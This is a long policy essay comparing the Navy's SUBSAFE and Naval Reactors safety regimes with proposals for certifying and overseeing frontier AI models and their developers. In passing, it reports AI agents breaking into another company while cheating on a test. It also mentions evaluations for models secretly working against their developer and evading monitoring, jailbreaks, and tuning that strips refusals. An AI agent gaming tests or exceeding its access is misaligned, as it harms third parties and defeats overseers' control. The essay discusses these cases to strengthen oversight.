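The specialist responsible for piping asks what other evidence there is, such as tests on pipe from the same batch, and what would happen if the pipe failed. He might refuse the request, accept a different test, or approve the waiver on condition that the submarine stays in shallow water until the yard has done the original test. The Navy keeps a record of his decision for the life of the submarine. The safety office can check whether the yard met his conditions and stop the certification if it didn't.

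The Navy has dealt with a larger version of this problem. *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015) describes pipe that reached submarines without all the tests in the military specification. A commercial standard had made some of those tests optional or dropped them, and both the distributors and the Navy's inspectors wrongly assumed that the military no longer required them. By the time the Navy noticed, shipbuilders had installed the pipe in critical systems. Engineers then had to decide whether the pipe was acceptable in each location and process a formal departure from the specification each time.

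Suppose an AI company that follows OpenAI's published process is a week from releasing a model, but a required test of the model's ability to break into computer networks needs two more weeks. The company's safety advisory group looks at the other results and recommends waiting. The company's leaders, who want to keep the release date, can reject that advice. The board's safety committee could delay the launch, but it depends on those leaders to tell it about the missing test.

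The leaders might not think of this as a waiver. Under its 2026 framework, OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Leaders could treat the unfinished test as one gap in that evidence and explain in writing why the remaining risk was acceptable, and they could be right. Under SUBSAFE, though, an item with a missing record has no basis for certification, so someone has to ask for an exception and someone else has to grant it.

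If the safety officer held independent technical authority, the release manager would need the officer's approval to release the model before the test was finished. The officer might agree to release it only to a small group of security researchers until then. If the officer refused even that, the chief executive could change the release date or remove the risky feature, but could not overrule the refusal.

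### Objections and replies

AI companies commonly pay senior staff partly in shares, so a safety officer who delays a release could lose a lot of money. The temptation to approve a release may be greatest just before a company sells shares to the public, as OpenAI is reportedly preparing to do. A company could pay the officer a fixed salary and require the officer to sell any shares on taking the job. This would be expensive and might put off some of the best candidates, and it would reduce the pressure without removing it. Navy engineers have no shares at stake, but Schaffer still cites cost and schedule pressure as a reason the Navy invests so much in checking compliance.

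Another problem is that the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it. The Navy has a similar problem, because most people who can judge submarine engineering come from the submarine community. It responds by giving them a separate reporting line and training successors. NASA's team found that the Navy command was losing about 750 engineers a year in the late 1990s. The command got permission to hire more young engineers than it immediately needed, so experienced staff could train them before leaving.

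An AI company could move researchers onto the safety officer's staff in the same way, as long as their later promotions did not depend on the product managers they had turned down. It could also recruit from outside. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before joining OpenAI's board safety committee. Deciding what these experts should enforce would be harder. The Navy bases its specifications for each new class of submarine on those for earlier classes, while an AI safety officer would have far fewer settled standards and would have to rely more on personal judgment.

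Bowman's view that safety should not belong to a separate department also counts against relying on one safety officer. If only the officer is responsible for saying no, everyone else may worry less about safety. At Naval Reactors, critical program decisions need the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the program manager, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). To avoid relying on one person, an AI company could similarly require the heads of security, capability testing and safeguards to agree to each release, while still letting only the safety officer grant waivers.

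The most serious objection is that the board can replace the officer. A fixed term and a rule requiring the board to publish its reasons for a dismissal would help, but neither would do much to stop a board determined to release a model. Anthropic's trust might restrain its board, but a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post, doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The commenter also thought that a company of Anthropic's legal type could put the public interest ahead of profit and win in court, as long as its directors had properly considered the shareholders. If so, the directors are already free to support a stubborn safety officer, but it is unclear whether they would.

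The Navy's leaders can also override their own rules, as they did with Scorpion. No internal arrangement can stop the people at the top from changing their minds, but a good one requires them to do so openly and on the record.

### What a company could do alone, and what needs law

A company could meet three of the five tests by changing its own rules to give the safety officer ownership of the requirements, the sole right to waive them and the power to stop a release. The company would give up little except some control over the schedule, and the chief executive could still make the final decision to release a model once the officer had agreed.

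An AI company could only partly meet the tests on appointment and pay. Its board could choose the officer, instead of leaving that to the chief executive, and could guarantee a salary and a testing budget. Product managers would then have no say over the officer's job, but the board would still control it and could also withdraw the officer's other powers. A voluntary promise to the government, such as the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, would not prevent the board from doing so. The director of Naval Reactors has a stronger position because Congress wrote the job's term and powers into law.

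Law is therefore most needed to protect the officer from dismissal and to stop a company from rewriting a requirement it can't meet. The rules in California and the European Union don't yet seem to go that far, since OpenAI itself wrote the detailed risk levels and procedures in its framework for complying with them. Agreements with state officials can add further constraints. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when making decisions about safety and security. This limits the reasons directors may use to overrule a safety officer, but it doesn't give an officer any powers.

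The private shipyards suggest a stronger arrangement. A safety officer could stay on the company's payroll, with the access and technical knowledge that outsiders often lack, but answer to an outside office that controlled the requirements. That office would decide on important waivers and could leave minor ones to the officer.

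## Could an outside body do for AI what Naval Reactors does for the Navy?

An outside office that controlled a developer's safety requirements would need a way to enforce them. Naval Reactors can do this by refusing to buy a reactor. Nobody has comparable power over a frontier developer, so the AI proposals rely on licences, audits, emergency orders or the company's consent.

### Four jobs in one office

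Naval Reactors buys the Navy's propulsion plants, directs their design, sets the rules for building and running them, and keeps its own representatives at the laboratories and shipyards that do the work. Most industries divide these jobs among separate organizations. An airline, for example, buys aircraft that a manufacturer designed and a government agency certified.

Each of Naval Reactors' jobs makes the others easier. Engineers who have directed a plant's design know enough to write sensible rules for it. Its resident representatives tell headquarters what a contractor might leave out. If a contractor resists, Naval Reactors can refuse to accept the plant, and the contractor can't easily sell a naval reactor to anyone else.

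Frontier developers have many customers besides the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026. By June the company had released another frontier model, Claude Fable 5. An AI regulator would also start out knowing less than the companies it regulated, which is rarely a problem for an office that directs the design itself.

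### How Washington stopped releases without a regulator

The federal government has nevertheless stopped some models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It requires agencies to develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that this access is voluntary and that the order explicitly rules out using the framework to license new models.

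*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 that same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. CNA reports that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by late July.

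The Commerce Department's role is much clearer than its reason for acting, which neither Thomas nor CNA gives. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Export controls normally limit what a company may supply to foreigners, but the government may have used them only because they were the legal power available.

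Under SUBSAFE, a shipyard that can't get a certificate knows which requirement it failed to meet. Officials may have told Anthropic privately what was wrong with Fable 5, but other developers could learn little from the suspension, and outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had fixed anything. Thomas thinks neither the developers nor the government want to keep improvising like this.

### An industry body under federal supervision

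In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

Under the plan that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and evaluators would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process was shown to work. That requirement would give the body real power, much as a submarine's need for a certificate gives power to the people who run SUBSAFE.

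Thomas had proposed a similar body in April and described its powers in more detail. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join. The body's technical staff would draft the rules and a government supervisor would approve them. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one. Separate enforcement staff would audit developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before use, even if the developer kept them in-house.

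Thomas would also give developers' safety officers direct access to the body's board, and might require the officers to be licensed by the body. They would remain employees of the developers but have professional ties outside their companies.

The board would also have to protect the body from politics. Thomas writes that, after Trump v. Slaughter, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore wants a private board whose members only the board can remove, and on which independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. If he is right about the law, an eight-year term like the Naval Reactors director's would protect the head of a new AI agency less than it seems to.

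Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026. In July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in which the body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas believes the full scheme needs a new law, and CNA reported in mid-October that Congress had not yet passed any federal AI law. None of the model safety proposals in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would create such a body.

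### Federal bills and blueprints

The main bill so far is the FRONTIER Act, dated 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations. These auditors would examine how a developer manages risk and report to federal overseers (AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

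Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a rival, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers a draft bill of its own. These three and ARI's blueprint would give the power to examine developers and stop models to quite different people:

| Proposal | Who examines the developer? | Who can stop a model, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order, if there is "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
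| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency, for 30 days before release and possibly 30 more | Release generally has to wait until the developer carries out the agency's recommendations, but can go ahead if the government misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request, if a model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
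| ARI's blueprint | Federal examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Named senior officials, for 72 hours unless they ask a court for longer |

The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government. A developer could release a model unless the government showed that it posed an imminent danger, whereas a submarine stays in port until the evidence of its safety is complete. Gottheimer's bill comes closer to the naval rule, though a slow government review would favour the developer. Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

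In a policy paper from June, OpenAI proposes building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI is part of a standards agency with no regulatory powers, so for now it can evaluate a model but can't block one.

ARI's blueprint has the most in common with Naval Reactors. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and could raise them but never reduce the safety they provide. A developer that missed a testing deadline could no longer simply give itself a longer one, as Anthropic did in 2024.

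A standing team of federal examiners would watch each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Of the proposals, this comes closest to Naval Reactors' resident representatives. The examiners would check whether the developer followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers could eventually do much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge whether the framework was good enough.

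ARI also wants developers' frameworks to include conditions for stopping work. If people disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until the dispute was settled. Similarly, any of SUBSAFE's three offices can hold up a certificate. But ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the law behind Naval Reactors has no expiry date.

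Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improves the prospects for stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

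Senator Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a rule closer to SUBSAFE's. Her framework would require independent auditors to verify that a developer had met federal safeguards before it released a model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But Republicans still hold the White House, and Crowell & Moring thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

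### Audit laws in the states

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. The laws regulate the auditors a company chooses to hire but don't require any company to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

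From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, have a financial interest likely to affect its judgment, or assign to an audit anyone who was materially responsible for the same work at the developer within the past 12 months.

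Companies have some reason to volunteer for an audit under SB 813, because a court can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from a model. According to AI Frontiers, an earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an approved organisation's standards. Connecticut has a pilot program for up to five such organisations, whose certificates would also help a company in court without fully protecting it.

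California may go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to work with national experts and produce recommendations by 16 November. He asked whether verifiers should work on site at frontier developers and whether the government should verify a "kill switch" for their models.

Congress could undo much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's 19 November version would let stricter state laws stand.

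### Evaluators inside the companies

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary, one-page document signed by the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, it calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks whether the company fixes its problems.

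President Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still matter in court because, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), voluntary commitments like these can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign.

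Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this. In September both pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with about the same access as an employee. Outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a test.

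Apollo, itself an evaluator, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Naval Reactors' representatives are similarly useful because they can watch how a contractor works as well as inspect what it delivers.

In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

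Accenture is an awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Rickover had a similar concern about whom his officers dined with.

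OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for success.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests.
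- Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators can use some unreleased models and training data and talk to some staff. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that this falls well short of an employee's access. The projects are short, evaluators can't read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the most useful things a resident inspector could do.

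The publication terms are better in some respects. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say these arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grudge, but they were closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so they know what outside investigators need. OpenAI presents the agreements as carrying out the White House accord and, as thezvi points out, doesn't mention its chief executive's earlier, stronger pledge.

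Even an evaluator with full access may have little influence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work may achieve little if the findings barely affect the company's decisions. A naval representative who finds a bad weld can report it to a customer that can refuse the plant. If METR finds a comparable flaw in an Anthropic or OpenAI model, the company itself will usually decide what to do about it.

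### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

Private verifiers may understand the technology better than a government agency, and competition might encourage them to keep their methods up to date. They can also pay more. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much. ARI thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably couldn't examine every developer continuously.

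Developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one, and competition might lower standards. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Several writers propose ways to weaken the connection between verifiers and the developers they check. Under ARI's blueprint, developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. If private verifiers took over most of the work, the government would assign one verifier for each type of risk and the developer would choose a second. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review.

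Thomas would fund his standards body with a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that it wouldn't depend on any single developer. Nguyen and colleagues would pay for writing the standards only with money from outside the industry. They would also tie funding from developers to guaranteed access over several years, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money. This could work well for ordinary accidents, which are common enough for insurers to learn from. It would be less reliable for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed the insurer's total assets, and the insurer would have little reason to worry about losses beyond that.

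SUBSAFE's audits are mostly peer review, but the Navy's safety office leads them. This is some evidence that experts from within an industry can check one another properly if the organisation under review doesn't choose them. Of the AI proposals, ARI's system of assigned verifiers is closest to this arrangement.

### Promoting and policing the same technology

Naval Reactors both promotes nuclear propulsion and regulates it. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same two jobs in civilian nuclear power, and critics accused it of going easy on the industry it was trying to build up. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but Naval Reactors kept both of its jobs.

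The combination may be safer in the Navy because the Navy suffers from its own mistakes. Its sailors live beside the reactors, and a serious accident would probably lead some foreign ports to turn its ships away. A dangerous AI model could mostly harm people with no connection to the developer or to the officials who approved it.

The FRONTIER Act, Gottheimer's bill and Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department an important role, although its traditional job is to promote American industry. Thomas accepts that the department leans towards business, but he would still put the supervisor there because CAISI's experts already work there and because he thinks any agency will now follow the party in power.

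The Commerce Department's handling of AI chips gives some grounds for concern. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the department's agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and the transfer doesn't prove favouritism, but a regulator with no duty to promote the industry would face less suspicion.

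Some of these problems would get worse if the government built frontier models itself. A central project could do all four of Naval Reactors' jobs, and a board of experts could judge whether its models were safe. But the officials in charge would want the project to succeed, perhaps before a rival country's did. The board would need the power to stop work, and its members would need protection from being dismissed by those officials. Otherwise the officials could put off safety work because they wanted the system in service, as the Navy did with Scorpion.

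## What would a certificate cover when the model keeps changing?

A company officer or government agency that issues a safety certificate has to define what it covers. A submarine's certificate covers a set of physical parts that stay the same between repairs. An AI developer can change a model's weights, harness or safeguards at any time, and each change might make the evidence behind the certificate out of date.

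### One valve, from construction to repair

The Naval Sea Systems Command decides which submarine systems come under SUBSAFE. These include systems that keep the ship under control as well as those that deal with flooding. The SUBSAFE boundary marks the part of each system where the strict requirements apply. In a seawater cooling system, for example, the boundary might include a pipe that carries full sea pressure but exclude the pipe beyond a valve that can shut the sea out.

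The boundary can move. Sullivan's 2003 testimony, which SpaceRef published, mentions that the Navy had redefined it as submarines became better at recovering.

The Navy first certifies a submarine's design and construction, then maintains the certification through every repair and upgrade, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002). For a valve in the cooling system, the original records would show what it is made of, where it came from, who installed it and which tests it passed. Workers must track such parts from purchase to installation so that nobody fits an untested one by mistake.

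Suppose the valve starts to leak five years later. Re-entry control would work roughly like this:

1. Before anyone loosens a bolt, a planner opens a record that identifies the valve, the joints on either side and the work to be done.
2. Mechanics take the valve apart and note every joint they disturb, including any that were not in the plan.
3. They replace the worn part with one whose paperwork meets the original requirements.
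4. They reassemble the valve and test it, along with each disturbed joint, under pressure.
5. Someone with the authority to do so reviews the record and closes it. Until then, the submarine can't rely on its certificate to dive.

Other people then check that the yard followed the procedure. *Integrated Fleet Maintenance*, part of a Navy maintenance manual, requires the ship's superior command to report that it has audited re-entry control and departures from specification before the "fast cruise", in which the crew rehearses going to sea while still tied to the pier. *Diver Life Support Systems*, which covers a separate certification for diving equipment, similarly requires units to keep repair records, follow re-entry control and report any failure of certified equipment. NAVSEA even requires work-control training for contractors whose jobs on a certified submarine have nothing to do with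 SUBSAFE.

Opening the joint is enough to start the procedure, so the mechanic doesn't have to judge whether the repair is important. The retest can still be small, because engineers can tell which joints the work disturbed, and repairing one valve doesn't change the metal in another.

### Five possible boundaries

An AI certificate could cover the weights alone, the weights with their safeguards, the model in its harness, the training run that produced it, or the developer as a whole.

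The weights are the easiest part to identify. They are stored in computer files, and software can calculate a short fingerprint of those files that changes if anyone alters a single number. This identifies the weights more reliably than a serial number identifies a valve. A certificate for the weights would catch any later tuning, as well as the quiet replacement of one model with another. It would miss everything outside the files, and a test from September 2026 shows how much that can leave out.

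ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI reasoning, tried OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models on equal terms, lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

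Astra's score also depended on the reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the maximum. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 96.7% even with the setting at "none". The same weights therefore produced scores from 17.5% to 99.9%, so a certificate that named only the weights would not show which level of performance the tests had covered.

Test conditions affect results in hacking tests as well as in puzzle games, which don't measure danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this with the security company Irregular and reports that evaluators need to let a model use a lot of computing power to understand its hacking skills.

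Developers don't always find the best setup before release. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a large improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Outsiders can find improvements too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have scored 99.95% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but ARC Prize's results make it plausible.

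Readers can also easily lose track of which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a certificate that didn't include the test conditions.

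If the certified boundary included the safeguards, it would cover classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and restrictions on who can use the model. OpenAI trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. The same weights can therefore behave differently for different users, so the system that flags them would need certifying too. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) that it found in earlier testing. This is a reasonable equivalent of pressure-testing a repaired joint, though it can't cover jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

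A certificate for the weights and safeguards together would catch a developer that loosened a safeguard because customers complained about refusals. It would miss improvements in the harness, and it would give no assurance about stolen weights run without the safeguards.

A certificate for the model in its harness would be most like a submarine's, because it would cover what people use. Changes such as new tools, longer memory and higher limits on computing would fall within its scope. But customers build their own harnesses, and no developer could certify them all. A developer could certify its own products by name and limit what the model can do in other harnesses. Or it could test the model in the strongest harness it expects anyone to build.

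Certifying one system at a time also misses what several can do together. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a powerful AI agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might seem acceptable when tested alone, but a developer that ran them together could create a serious risk.

A certificate for the training run would cover the period before release, when a model can already do harm. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the most capable OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was not yet public. Nobody can test the finished model when a run begins, so a certificate issued then could cover only the conditions of the work, such as security, monitoring and when the developer will stop and test.

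It is also hard to say where a training run begins and ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that anyone writing a law with a computing threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, would have to answer. Should the total include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the work lost when a run fails and restarts? Does the run ever end if a model keeps learning from its customers? Anyone issuing a certificate for a training run would have to answer the same questions.

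Even a precise definition can miss the important models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside a California bill of the same year, which used the 10²⁶ threshold. Models in that family also improve when they are given more computing power to answer a question, and no measure of their original training would show that improvement.

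### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law on frontier AI should apply to the company. They call models a "leaky abstraction" for the risks, meaning that much of the danger in AI development lies outside any one model. Their sample rule would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

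American regulators often oversee how banks and insurers behave as companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a pill usually stays the same after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. The company keeps running and changing its systems after customers start using them, so regulators have to watch how the company behaves.

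This boundary covers problems that testing a model would not reveal, such as a foreign government stealing an important algorithm, a saboteur getting a job at the company, or managers secretly abolishing a safety committee. It also covers models that the developer uses only for its own work. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules triggered by a model's dangerous properties could discourage developers from looking for those properties. A rule triggered by spending doesn't create that incentive.

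A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to deal with this, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They are less confident about companies behind the frontier. If dangerous capabilities became cheap and widespread, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss many of the people who had them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

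A rule about the company also can't establish whether a particular update is safe to release. The Navy audits shipyards but still certifies each submarine, and AI would probably need both checks. The law could place general duties on the developer, while each certificate covered a particular set of weights, its safeguards, a named harness and a limit on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for requirements about models within a law aimed at companies, though they don't propose certificates.

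### A re-entry rule for AI

With that boundary, a developer would have to open a record before making any change inside it. The type of change would determine how much the developer had to test again:

| Change | When it reopens the certificate | What the developer retests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning, or anything else that alters the weights | Always | Dangerous capabilities, refusals, and whether the model stays within its instructions |
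| New tools, memory or instructions in the harness | When the model can reach, remember or do something new | Every capability that the new feature might strengthen |
| More computing at use | When the limit rises above the highest level tested | The same capabilities at the new limit |
| Removing or weakening a safeguard | Always, even for one customer or an internal test | Misuse and unauthorised actions without that safeguard |
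| A new discovery about an unchanged model | When the discovery contradicts the evidence for the certificate | The claim in question and any decisions based on it |

Internal tests should be included because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during one. Axios reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in its test environment. There is good reason to do this, since a test can't measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses every hacking task. Under the re-entry rule, though, reducing the safeguards would open the boundary, and before the test began someone would have to confirm that other protections, such as isolation from the internet, were working.

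Of all the changes to a model, tuning fits the naval procedure least well. A mechanic can list the joints that a repair disturbed, but an engineer who tunes a model to write better legal documents can't assume that its hacking skills stayed the same. The developer would therefore need to test the model broadly after any tuning. Changes to the harness are easier to isolate. If the only change is a new calendar tool, the developer can concentrate on what the model might do with a calendar.

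Suppose a company adds a feature that lets its model keep its hidden reasoning between requests, like the one in the Provider Adapter harness. The engineer would record that the weights and safeguards were unchanged, then repeat the hacking tests with the feature on. If the model's scores rose sharply, customers would keep using the old harness until the safety authority decided what to do. If the scores hardly changed, the authority could close the record and the company could release the feature that week.

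This would still be a lot of work for a company that changes its products constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it makes little sense to demand major disclosures every time a developer slightly adjusts a model or its harness. They are right about disclosures to the government, but an internal record takes much less work, and many of the tests can run automatically. A developer could also save up small changes and test them together, much as a shipyard does many repairs during one overhaul. The Navy already certifies some of the software that controls its submarines, so it has experience with parts that people can change without altering the hardware.

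### Triggers in current frameworks and dynamic safety cases

Frontier safety frameworks already require new assessments after some changes. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models and to significant changes in how people can use an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It also covers minor updates that bring unexpectedly large improvements. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a roughly fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up.

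These triggers overlap considerably with the table. The main difference is that the developer often has to judge whether a change is significant before deciding how thoroughly to test it. Changing two harness settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, though the change might not have looked significant beforehand. It would be safer to start the procedure for every listed change and judge the change's importance from the test results.

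Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest another way to avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would work better than a list of named models because the duty would be the same whether the developer called the change a release, an update or a new feature. Disclosure between reports would still depend on the developer's forecast of what the change would do.

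A safety case offers a more precise way to state when approval runs out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The case describes the model's training, safeguards and access, and its argument is valid only under those conditions. It also allows for a year of expected progress in harnesses and prompting after release, and for further training that uses up to about 10% of the computing in the original run. If the developer exceeds either allowance, it must prepare a new case.

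The allowance for progress is useful because it covers improvements made by outsiders, which a developer's re-entry record would miss. But a year's expected progress might arrive in a day. Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter would have used up an allowance based on its Standard score. The computing limit is easier to enforce, but 10% may be far too generous for some risks, because a small amount of tuning can remove a model's refusals. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that a real case like it would be sound.

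Some industries keep assessing and updating a safety case for as long as the system is in use. With a *dynamic* safety case, an AI developer would do the same, connecting each claim to measurements it kept taking after release. For instance, if the case depended on the model failing at a certain kind of attack and the model succeeded in a later test, that part of the argument would automatically come under review.

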